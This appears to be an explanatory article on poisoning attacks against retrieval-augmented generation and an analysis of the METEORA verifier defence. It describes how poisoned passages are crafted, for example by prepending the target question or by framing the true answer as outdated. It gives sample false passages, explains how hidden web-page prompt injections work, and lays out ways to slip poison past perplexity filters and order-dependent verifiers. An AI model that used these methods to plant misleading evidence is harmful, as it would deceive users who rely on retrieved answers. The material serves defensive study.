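# Semantic verification of retrieved evidence as a defence against poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

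## Poisoned documents and the idea of checking evidence before answering

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages fetched from a document collection along with each question it has to answer. The collection may be Wikipedia, a hospital's guidelines, a company's internal files or the open web. The passages supply information that the model's training didn't cover, such as facts about later events. Without that information, language models tend to produce made-up answers.

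Anyone who can add text to the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation system searches can try to plant an answer in it. A passage planted to make the system answer wrongly is called a *poisoned passage*, and any other passage is called clean. *Semantic verification* is a defence against poisoned passages. Before the system writes its answer, a language model called the *verifier* judges each retrieved passage by its meaning and discards those that fail.

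### From question to answer

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Long before anyone asks it, the operator of the system has split every document in the collection into passages, often of about a hundred words, and has run each passage through an encoder. The encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, such that texts on similar matters get similar lists. When the question arrives, the *retriever* embeds it as well and scores every passage $T$ against the question $Q$:

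$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is usually a dot product or cosine similarity. The $k$ highest-scoring passages, commonly five or ten, go to the *generator*, the language model that writes the final answer. If one of them is a news item about Sam Altman running the company, the generator answers "Sam Altman".

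No step in this procedure tests whether a passage is true. The score measures closeness of topic, and the generator treats the passages it receives as evidence.

### The two conditions a poisoned passage must meet

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents the foundational attack exploiting this gap. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read the rest of it and has no access to the generator. The attacker chooses a target question and a false target answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the question about OpenAI. The attack works only if the retriever ranks the planted passage among the top $k$ and the generator gives the target answer when given that passage.

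Zou and colleagues wrote a separate piece of text for each condition and joined the two. To steer the answer, they asked GPT-4 for a text of about 30 words that would lead a model to say "Tim Cook", tested that text by itself, and asked again if it failed. This took one to three requests on average. The resulting text is written like business news and says that in 2024 Cook, known for leading Apple, surprisingly joined OpenAI as its chief executive. To get the passage retrieved, they put the target question in front of it, which makes the passage closely match the question. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also adjust the front part word by word to maximise the similarity score.

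They planted five such passages per question among the 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages that accompany Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions. A RAG system built on Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 target questions. They also tested other kinds of planted text in the same set-up and found that neither condition is enough alone.

| Planted text | Share of planted passages that reached the generator | Questions answered as the attacker wished |
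|---|---|---|
| The target question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Garbled text tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Garbled text tuned to make a model give the target answer | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the target answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question plus false statement | 96% | 97% |

These numbers are outdated. Zou and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, but they attacked generators from 2023. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because with five planted passages and $k = 5$, the generator often saw only poisoned text. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test shows whether a model follows its context, but not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. Zou and colleagues found that the attack weakened when most of the five passages were clean.

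### What poison looks like to a reader

Some poisoned documents are gibberish. An attack that Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 optimises strings of characters until the retriever returns them for many different questions. A person would spot these strings at once, and they contain nothing for the generator to repeat, which explains the 1% in the table.

Other poisoned documents contain instructions to the model, such as to output "Tim Cook" whenever someone asks about OpenAI's CEO. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker can hide the instruction from human visitors to a web page by putting it in a comment in the page's code or in text too small or too pale to read.

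Without the pasted question, PoisonedRAG's passages are ordinary, well-written false statements. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack, AuthChain, that links several fabricated claims about the people and things in the question, then adds institutional endorsements and recent dates, so that a single passage looks more credible than competing genuine passages.

The most troublesome kind of poisoned passage includes the true answer but calls it outdated. This approach comes from CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which allows the attacker only one passage per question. According to Korn, such a passage typically states that many outdated sources give the old answer and that the latest data confirm the new one. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands this into a short narrative. For example,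 a RAG system asked who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* might retrieve a passage stating that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise, that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected a labelling error, and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. Everything in the passage is invented except the true answer, Greg Wise.

Such text works against newer models, and it works even when most of the retrieved passages are clean. Korn used GPT-5-mini as the generator and planted one CorruptRAG passage per question, so that at most one passage in ten was poisoned. The retriever found correct evidence for all 921 test questions. A plain RAG system still gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without poison. Korn also compared CorruptRAG with a plainly written false passage. In three of the four system designs tested, most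 of CorruptRAG's advantage came from its framing and not from better retrieval. Lu and colleagues report success on 61% to 91% of questions with a single document, but their collections were far smaller (fewer than 130 clean passages for Natural Questions), so a planted passage had much less competition than it would among millions.

### Why similarity and perplexity miss fluent falsehoods

Filtering by the similarity scores already available is the simplest defence, but it is unreliable because poisoned passages can score as highly as good evidence. Wei and colleagues compared poisoned and clean passages fetched for the same questions and found a large share of the pairs in the middle-to-high range of similarity, too close for the score to separate them. Judging relevance more carefully hardly helps either. Zou and colleagues attacked CRAG, a RAG variant that also grades fetched passages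 for quality, and still succeeded on 78% of the Natural Questions targets because the poisoned passages were relevant to the questions.

Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that the original PoisonedRAG passages copy the question, which leaves traces in wording and embeddings that make the passages easy to filter. Their own attack therefore leaves out the copied question and scatters the false material among harmless text.

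Perplexity, the other common filter, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns each token $x_i$ a probability given the ones before it. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A text has a perplexity of 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten. Gibberish scores far higher, and a perplexity filter discards any text above a threshold. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) refines this by splitting each text into two chunks and comparing their perplexities, on the assumption that poisoned text is uneven. This suits a passage with a tuned front part attached to a fluent back part, but a passage that a language model wrote in one go should not have this unevenness.

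Perplexity works well against garbled text but poorly against fluent poison. *MIRAGE* (2025), which presents a fluent attack, reports a median log-perplexity near 5 for one kind of optimised string and about 1 for both its own poison and clean text. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), another fluent attack, a perplexity threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of the poisoned passages, and trained detectors caught about a third. Detection rates for Zhong and colleagues' gibberish ranged from 67% to 94%.

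Perplexity filters can miss poisoned passages because perplexity measures fluency, and a language model can write false statements as fluently as true ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), clean passages from Natural Questions had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, because real documents include tables, fragments and odd names. The poisoned passages clustered tightly around 12.2. The filter's area under the curve was 0.548, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is the chance that the filter ranks a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random clean one. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text, so the usual filter, which discards text with high perplexity, missed all of it. Reversing the filter to discard unusually fluent text would have removed the most reliable legitimate passages.

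### Poison outside the laboratory

People do plant text for AI systems to find, and the systems sometimes cite it. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept that no web page mentioned, posted articles about it from ordinary accounts on public platforms, and questioned ten AI search services. Eight cited the articles within seven days. The researchers also paid a marketing vendor $14 to spread a made-up research topic, and one service cited the vendor's posts within an hour, though this was a single purchase.

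An invented concept is the easiest case for an attacker because there is no competing evidence. Once a service had begun to cite the posts, 32.2% of its answers on the invented concept repeated their distinctive claims, compared with 3.5% on an opinion topic that already had plenty of discussion. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a similarly reassuring test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

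Hidden instructions are common on the web but mostly crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed instances, drawn from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and from two internet-scanning services. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. In trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%. Google ran a similar search and found mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, but malicious instances grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

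### How researchers score attacks and defences

The *attack success rate* is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Researchers calculate it differently, so rates from different papers are only roughly comparable. Zou and colleagues count a success if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. Wei and colleagues also require that the reply not support the correct answer. If the attacker's answer is Tim Cook and the system replies, "Some sources name Tim Cook, but the CEO is Sam Altman," only Zou and colleagues would count a success. Korn excludes questions that the system gets wrong even without poisoned documents.

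For a filter, *detection precision* is the share of flagged passages that are poisoned, and *detection recall* is the share of poisoned passages that the filter flags. Imagine 1,000 passages, 50 of them poisoned. A filter flags 60, and 45 of those are poisoned. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall 45/50, or 90%. The *F1 score* combines the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

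and comes to about 0.82 here. (Zou and colleagues use the same three words for something else, namely how many planted passages the retriever fetches.)

A filter's precision depends heavily on how rare poisoned passages are. A filter that catches every poisoned passage and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones has a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half poisoned. In a batch of 10,000 passages with ten poisoned, it would flag those ten and about 100 clean ones, for a precision of 9%.

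An *entailment check* tests whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A small trained classifier usually performs the check. For example, the sentence "Altman has run OpenAI as chief executive since 2019" supports the claim "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI." The sentence "Tim Cook is now OpenAI's only chief executive" contradicts the claim, and "OpenAI is based in San Francisco" does neither. When two texts conflict, the check cannot determine which one is true.

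### What a verifier can compare a passage with

A model that reads a passage in isolation has little evidence for judging whether it is poisoned. *MIRAGE* tests GPT-4o mini as a classifier of poisoned and harmless documents, and the classifier labelled fluently written poisoned documents as harmless.

Asking the generator to be careful is not enough either. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions among the retrieved passages while it answered. The attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model endorsed planted claims even when it had noted the contradiction in its written reasoning. The rate dropped to 10% when a separate step first classified the retrieved documents as dangerous or safe, and the model relied on its own knowledge if they looked dangerous. This result supports checking evidence before the model starts to answer.

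The check must then compare the passage with a stated reason for using it, the model's own knowledge, or the other passages. *Ranking Free RAG* (2025) introduces METEORA, a system whose verifier uses all three.

The passage about Tim Cook illustrates how differently these checks behave. A reason for using a passage, written from the question alone, might be that it names the current chief executive and dates the appointment. The poisoned passage does both. A model trained on information about Sam Altman could reject the passage, but the supposed change of leadership may postdate its training, and people use RAG largely for questions that the model cannot answer alone. Comparing the passages makes the one about Cook stand out if the other four name Altman, but not if the attacker planted all five, because they would then agree.

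## How rationales are written and used to choose passages

For each question, METEORA uses a language model to write several *rationales*, which are reasons for using a passage. The system uses them to choose among the retrieved passages, and later to help the verifier check the chosen ones. The choosing step replaces the re-ranker, a model that many RAG systems use to sort retrieved passages by relevance before passing on the top few. This step matters for security because a poisoned passage can't do harm if the system never chooses it.

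In METEORA, the model writes the rationales from the question alone, without seeing any passage. Each rationale describes what useful evidence would look like. Some descriptions of the system can suggest instead that each passage gets its own rationale. The lay summary of *Ranking Free RAG* says the system evaluates each piece of evidence and "asks for a reason why", and the full text mentions "requiring coherent rationales per evidence".

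### A description of what to look for

One example in *Ranking Free RAG* is a question about the privacy policy of TickTick, a to-do list app: can it view my real name? The rationale is an instruction to search for terms like "real name", "PII" (personally identifiable information) or "user information", especially in sections on the collection, use or disclosure of data. It comes with instructions for the verifier to flag a passage that is inconsistent about real names or contradicts other verified parts of the policy.

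This rationale could apply to almost any app. It contains no prediction about the answer, so it matches passages stating that TickTick collects real names as well as passages stating that it never does.

The model's prompt contains instructions to write several distinct search strategies per question, along with worked examples. For the question "What are the limitations of this approach?", about a research paper, the example reply contains ten rationales. One points to sections titled "Limitations" or "Threats to Validity", and another to caveats about human annotators. The sample code on METEORA's project page, *Ranking-free evidence selection for sensitive-domain RAG* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026), sets the number of rationales to four.

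Because the model writes the rationales without access to the passages, a poisoned passage cannot influence the rationales, even if it contains instructions addressed to a language model. But they also can't reflect anything suspicious about the passages.

### Training the rationale generator

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, writes the rationales. It can do this from the prompt alone, but METEORA's developers also train it to write better ones using direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which trains a language model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. Before then, developers usually trained a separate model to score outputs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores, but DPO needs neither step.

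METEORA's developers build preference pairs from existing question-answer datasets, in which experts have already marked the sentences that contain each answer. Such pairs normally come from people who compare outputs, but this method doesn't require anyone to judge the rationales. For example, if a question asks which state's law governs a marketing contract, the experts may have marked a clause naming Nevada. A rationale about choice-of-law provisions becomes a preferred example if it leads the system to that clause, while a rationale that leads to another part of the contract becomes a rejected one.

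For a question $q$, the correct passage $e$, a preferred rationale $r_w$ and a rejected rationale $r_l$, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_w\mid q,e)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_w\mid q,e)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_l\mid q,e)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_l\mid q,e)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(r_w\mid q,e)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred rationale, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r_w\mid q,e)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the preferred rationale more likely. The other logarithm measures the same thing for the rejected rationale, so the difference between them shows how much training has favoured the preferred rationale over the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts this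 difference to a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

The factor $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to the frozen copy, and METEORA sets it to 0.05. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred rationale and halves that of the rejected one. The lead is now $\log 4$, about 1.39. Multiplied by 0.05, this is 0.069, and the loss falls only to 0.659. With $\beta = 1$, it would have fallen to 0.223. With a low $\beta$, training therefore keeps pushing the model further from the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each training step gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

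This loss measures only whether a rationale led to the passage that the experts had marked, not whether that passage is true.

An appendix to *Ranking Free RAG* describes a different way of making the preference pairs. The model explains why a relevant passage is relevant, then tries to justify an irrelevant one in the same way. The first explanation counts as preferred and the second as rejected. This would train the model to justify passages it has been shown, which is closer to what the lay summary describes. The project page matches the main text, where the preferred rationales are those that led to the right evidence. Neither method includes a passage that is relevant but false.

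The model is also given both the question and the correct passage (the $e$ in the formula) during training, but only the question in use, since finding the correct passage is the task. The developers treat this as an approximation and point to the selection results as evidence that it works. It probably works best for documents with a predictable layout. Nearly every privacy policy has a section on data collection, so a model can guess how the relevant passage will be worded. It has much less basis for a guess when the question is about an unusual event.

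### From rationales to passages

To compare rationales with passages, METEORA embeds both with an encoder called SBERT. For each rationale $r_i$ in the set $R$, the system keeps the passage $e_j$ with the highest cosine similarity:

$$E_v = \Big\{\arg\max_{e_j \in E}\ \cos(r_i, e_j)\ :\ r_i \in R\Big\}$$

Four rationales therefore yield at most four passages, and fewer if two rationales pick the same one. The developers call this step pairing.

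SBERT compresses the rationale into one vector and the passage, typically 512 tokens long, into another, and a particular phrase can get lost in either. No part of the system carries out the search that the rationale describes. In a failed example from *Ranking Free RAG*, someone asks whether a contract caps liability, and one rationale recommends looking for phrases such as "shall not exceed". The system didn't select the correct passage, even though it contains those exact words.

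Pairing can also miss evidence that fits the rationales as a group but isn't the best match for any one of them. METEORA therefore averages the embeddings of all the rationales and ranks every passage by its similarity to the average. A fixed number of passages suits some questions and not others, so METEORA cuts the list off at an elbow, a point where similarity suddenly falls. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which proposes another flexible cutoff, calls a single global one "inherently brittle".

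Suppose the six best passages have similarities of 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52. The drops from each to the next are 0.02, 0.02, 0.23, 0.02 and 0.01. To see whether a drop is unusual, the system computes its z-score, which is the drop minus the average drop, divided by the standard deviation of the drops. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation about 0.085, so the third drop has a z-score of

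$$\frac{0.23 - 0.06}{0.085} \approx 2$$

and the others are all near −0.5. The system cuts at the third drop and keeps three passages.

*Ranking Free RAG* gives no threshold for the z-score and says only that it "deviates notably from the mean". The threshold matters for short lists because no z-score among $n$ drops can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. With the five drops in this example, the limit is 2, so a threshold of 3 would find no elbow however steep the fall. If it finds no elbow, the system uses the point where the size of the drops changes most. Here that is between the second and third drops, and the formula, taken literally, would keep two passages instead of three.

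The last step adds the passages just before and after each selected one, because splitting a document can separate a clause from the sentence that qualifies it. If the earlier steps chose passages 14, 15 and 40 of a contract, the system adds 13, 16, 39 and 41, then sends all seven to the verifier.

### How well selection finds evidence

METEORA's developers tested selection on six datasets of contracts, merger agreements, privacy policies, financial reports and research papers. Recall here is the share of the expert-marked evidence that the system selects, and precision is the share of selected passages that contain such evidence. *Ranking Free RAG* reports an average recall of 0.93 and precision of 0.19 for METEORA, while the re-ranker with the best recall reached 0.81 with the same precision. On each dataset, every re-ranker returned as many passages as METEORA selected on average.

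METEORA's lead is widest for long documents. On merger agreements, which average about 350,000 tokens, it found 72% of the evidence, compared with 50% for the best re-ranker. On financial reports of about 700 tokens, it did slightly worse than the best re-ranker, finding 95% compared with 98%.

The table suggests where the lead comes from by comparing the separate steps with re-ranking by SBERT, the same encoder, on privacy policies (PrivacyQA) and commercial contracts (CUAD).

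| Method | PrivacyQA recall | PrivacyQA precision | CUAD recall | CUAD precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing only | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Pairing and pooled ranking | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Both, plus neighbouring passages | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Re-ranking with SBERT | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Before METEORA adds neighbouring passages, its recall is only one or two points above SBERT's, though it selects fewer passages. Most of its final lead comes from the neighbours, which the re-rankers were not allowed to add. A fairer comparison would let a re-ranker add the passages on either side of its top choices, and this might close much of the gap.

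The project page also advertises that METEORA needs 80% less evidence to match the re-rankers' recall. That average depends heavily on ContractNLI, a set of non-disclosure agreements, where METEORA found all the evidence with three passages and the re-rankers needed all 64. The advertised 33.34% gain in answer accuracy comes from 100 sampled answers per dataset, graded by GPT-4o, and covers only questions for which every method had found the correct passage.

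*Bridging Semantic Gaps in RAG through Generated Context Knowledge Fusion* (Du, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what METEORA's flexible cutoff and preference training contribute. Its system uses the same averaging and z-score rule, but its model writes five hypothetical passages per question instead of rationales. Across three sets of general-knowledge questions, the flexible cutoff gave 65.4% correct answers, compared with 64.3% for the best fixed number of passages, 20. Without preference training, the system scored 64.0%. The trained model also writes the final answers, so this small drop may not come from worse passage selection. The tests included no poisoned documents.

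### What selection does to poison

*Ranking Free RAG* claims that preference training makes rationale writing "more robust against poisoned content". But the training pairs come from the original question-answer datasets, so the rejected rationales reflect natural errors, not attacks. This is a serious limitation because natural errors usually involve passages on a different topic, such as an assignment clause when the question is about governing law, while a poisoned passage is on topic but gives the wrong answer.

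The developers' own example of poison shows the difficulty. The question is who can see the jobs that a user posts on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. The passage marked as correct says that the site records usage information, including location, internet address and communications, but doesn't mention job posts. The poisoned passage discusses them at length and ends by assuring users that nobody else can see them. A rationale for this question would presumably describe passages about the visibility of job posts or about sharing them with third parties, and the poisoned passage fits that description better than the correct one.

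*Ranking Free RAG* does not report how many poisoned passages the selection step removes on its own. Its detection results measure only how well the verifier catches the poisoned passages that selection let through.

Evidence from ordinary re-rankers suggests that passage selection can stop crude poison. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack against a system that splits documents into short passages and re-ranks them. With GPT-4o as the generator and questions from Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 13%. Splitting broke up the poisoned documents, and the re-ranker favoured passages that were coherent and answered the question by themselves. But poison written to have those qualities still succeeded 92% of the time. METEORA scores passages differently, so these numbers don't apply to it. It probably shares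 the weakness, though, since an attacker can write a passage that closely matches a description of useful evidence.

The elbow rule may even help a well-matched poisoned passage. Suppose one scores 0.95 and the clean passages follow at 0.70, 0.69, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.65. The first drop is by far the largest, so the pooled ranking keeps only the poisoned passage. Clean passages can still be selected through pairing, but only if they beat the poisoned one on at least one rationale. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (2025), which also cuts at gaps in similarity, penalizes stopping too near the top of the list, whereas METEORA's rule takes the first unusual drop, wherever it is.

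Adding neighbouring passages gives attackers another route, because a neighbour is included for its position and doesn't have to match any rationale. Someone who can edit an existing document could put a false statement next to a true one, so that selecting the true one also brings in the false one. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces wrong answers back to the text that caused them, lists modifying documents among the things attackers can commonly do. This is a realistic assumption for a wiki or a shared company folder. METEORA's developers did something similar in their poisoning test, inserting each false text into the document that held the correct passage.

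An attacker who can only add new documents may benefit too, because the neighbours of a planted passage are also the attacker's text. A harmless, relevant passage could match the rationales while the next passage contains the false statement. Adding neighbours would also rejoin the pieces of a poisoned document that splitting had separated, undoing part of the protection that Nie and colleagues observed.

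It helps somewhat when the false statement appears next to the true one, because both then reach the verifier, which may detect the contradiction.

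## How the verifier discards passages, and how much poison it caught

METEORA checks each selected passage before passing it to the generator. The verifier is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same small model that writes the rationales and, in the developers' experiments, the answers. It has no special training in recognising poison and relies only on a prompt. In the developers' test it caught a little under half of the poisoned passages that reached it, and most of the passages it discarded were clean.

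### What the verifier receives and what it can flag

For each passage, the prompt contains the question, the rationales (under the label "Flagging Instructions"), the verifier's summaries of earlier passages, and the full text of the passage. The verifier outputs a yes or no on whether to flag the passage, the type of flag, and a summary of the passage. METEORA discards every flagged passage and sends the others to the generator.

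The verifier uses three types of flag. A *factual violation* marks a passage that conflicts with established facts, which in practice means the model's own knowledge. A *contradiction* marks a passage that conflicts with passages the verifier has already accepted. An *instruction violation* marks a passage that does not meet the criteria in a rationale.

Suppose the question is which state's law governs a marketing contract, and the contract names Nevada. A passage describing Nevada as a Canadian province would be a factual violation. A passage about delivery dates would be an instruction violation if the rationale requires a choice-of-law clause. A false passage naming Delaware would be a contradiction only if the verifier had already accepted the one naming Nevada. Otherwise, the verifier would not flag the Delaware passage, because it is on topic and plausible.

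The prompt also makes the verifier lenient. The verifier should flag a factual error only if it is more than 90% confident, and should "Assume validity unless strong evidence to the contrary exists." The developers say they favour precision, meaning they would rather miss some poison than discard good evidence. This is sensible for contracts and financial reports, where a single clause may hold the whole answer.

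The software can't enforce the 90% threshold, though, because the verifier's reply has no field for confidence. The rule therefore depends on how a small model interprets the number. It also covers only factual errors. The prompt sets no confidence level for instruction violations, which were by far the most common flag in the experiment.

### When the poisoned passage comes first

*Ranking Free RAG* describes the passages as processed independently, but the prompt includes summaries of earlier passages, so the decision on the fifth passage depends partly on what the verifier wrote about the first four.

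Running summaries save work because they need only 20 calls for 20 passages. Comparing every pair among $n$ passages takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 190 for 20 passages, as Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) point out in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*.

The drawback is that once the verifier accepts the first passage, it checks later ones against it. If it reads the poisoned passage about Tim Cook first in the OpenAI chief executive example, there are no summaries yet for the passage to contradict. The passage fits the rationale, and the model can't be 90% sure that no change of leadership happened after its training, so the verifier accepts it and records that Cook now runs OpenAI. The true passage about Sam Altman then conflicts with an accepted one, which counts against it under the rules. If the verifier applies the rules as written, the generator receives only poisoned text.

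How often this could happen depends on the order and on how many clean passages state the true answer. If the order is random and $m$ clean passages state it, the poisoned passage comes before all of them with probability

$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

That is one in five with four such passages and one in two with only one. Contracts often state a term only once, so the one-in-two case may be common in METEORA's domains. An attacker could also do better than chance. If the system checks the best-matching passages first, a passage written to match the question will tend to be checked early. If it checks passages in document order, someone who can edit the document can put the false statement above the true one.

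Research on order effects in other tasks gives mixed evidence on how much this matters. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models on biomedical questions with conflicting documents. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 2.1 to 19.3 percentage points (11.1 on average). *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found no detectable effect of listing a document first in nine of ten models when they received all the documents in full at once. Models that searched step by step seemed more sensitive to order, but much of this may be because they never opened some of the documents. Opus 5, for example, never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it saw the wrong document listed first but also opened the right one.

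METEORA's verifier falls between these set-ups. It reads every passage in full, which should help, but it reads them one at a time and has only summaries of the earlier ones. It is also much smaller than most current models. The developers could measure the effect of passage order by running the check again in reverse order and counting how many decisions change.

The summaries may hide contradictions even when the true passage comes first. The prompt's sample reply starts its summary with "This chunk discusses ...", which encourages the verifier to describe the topic instead of recording the claims. If the verifier summarises the Nevada clause as a passage that discusses governing law, a later passage naming Delaware does not contradict the summary. Even a good summary could leave out the date or amount that would expose a false passage.

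Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, measured a similar loss of information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose between two candidate answers, either with the answers in view or using only evidence the model had extracted in an earlier call. Using only the extracted evidence lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points. The size of the loss may not carry over to METEORA, because the task is different and METEORA's verifier at least has the current passage in full.

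A verifier may also rely too heavily on its summaries. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that had to judge whether documents were current, using the texts and a record. When the record had a gap, the models missed faults they could catch from the texts alone. With a warning that the record was incomplete, or wording that gave it less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the faults they had missed, but they also raised more false alarms. The smaller Gemma caught at most 5 of 24 such faults however the researchers presented the record. METEORA's prompt gives the earlier passages more authority by calling them "verified".

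### The poisoning experiment

The developers tested the verifier on the same six datasets they had used for passage selection. They randomly picked 30% of the questions in each dataset and planted one poisoned text for each of those questions. To create each text, they gave a language model the question and the correct passage. They told it to invent a wrong but plausible answer in the style of the correct one, then write about 100 words that might mislead a model into choosing the wrong answer.

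Law-Chat and FinMA, models trained on legal and financial text, wrote the poison for those fields so that it would sound like the real documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both wrote and checked the poison for the research papers. All three are small models from 2023 and 2024. Attackers could now use much better models to write poison, although a current system could also use a better verifier.

The table combines detection results from the 2025 preprint of *Ranking Free RAG*, for passages of 512 tokens (64 for the financial reports). The only baseline was a perplexity filter. Recall is calculated only over the poisoned passages that METEORA had selected.

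| Dataset | Verifier precision | Verifier recall | Verifier F1 | Perplexity filter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreements (ContractNLI) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Privacy policies (PrivacyQA) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Research papers (QASPER) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Merger agreements (MAUD) | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
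| Commercial contracts (CUAD) | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The perplexity filter's average F1 was 0.10, and the developers advertise the difference as a 4.4-fold gain. That gain depends on passage length. The preprint also gives results for shorter passages on the five datasets other than FinQA. Averaging their precision and recall gives the following F1 scores.

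| Passage length | Verifier F1 | Perplexity filter F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 256 tokens | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 512 tokens | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The verifier is better than the perplexity filter at every passage length, but the headline comparison uses the length at which the filter did worst. At 128 tokens the gain is about 1.7-fold, and on non-disclosure agreements the filter was more precise than the verifier, at 0.69 against 0.62. A likely reason is that longer passages contain more clean text, which hides any oddity in the poison when perplexity is averaged over the passage. A hundred words of poison come to roughly 130 tokens, so if the developers split the documents after planting it, it would fill most of a 128-token passage but only a quarter of a 512-token one.

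A perplexity filter is also easy to beat when the poison is fluent. The experiment shows that a language model reading for meaning does better than a measure of fluency, but not that the rationales are responsible. The developers credit the flagging instructions for the result, but they didn't run the only comparison that could test this claim, which is between the verifier and the same model simply asked to spot false or suspicious passages.

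### How many clean passages the verifier discards

With the average precision and recall, out of 100 poisoned passages that reach the verifier, it catches 47 and lets 53 through. Since the 47 make up 41% of everything it flags, the total number of flags is

$$\frac{47}{0.41} \approx 115,$$

and about 68 of the discarded passages are clean.

In the experiment, more than half of the verifier's flags were wrong, and recall was higher than precision on four of the six datasets. This is unexpected, because a verifier that assumes passages are valid and favours precision should flag few passages and usually be right.

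Yet the verifier removed little useful evidence. Adding it reduced the share of expert-marked answer passages in METEORA's selection from 94% to 93%. The verifier can discard many clean passages and still keep most of the evidence because clean passages vastly outnumber poisoned ones. METEORA selected between 3 and 33 passages per question, depending on the dataset, averaging about 12. If 100 poisoned passages belong to 30% of the questions, there are about 333 questions and 3,900 clean passages. Discarding 68 of those clean passages is an error rate of under 2%. If the developers counted flags only on the poisoned questions, the rate is about 6%. Most of the discarded clean passages probably weren't needed, since only about a fifth of the selected passages contain expert-marked evidence.

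The verifier wrongly flags a fairly small share of clean passages, and its precision is low largely because poisoned passages are rare. At 41%, it is still better than chance, since flagging passages at random would have given a precision of 8% at best.

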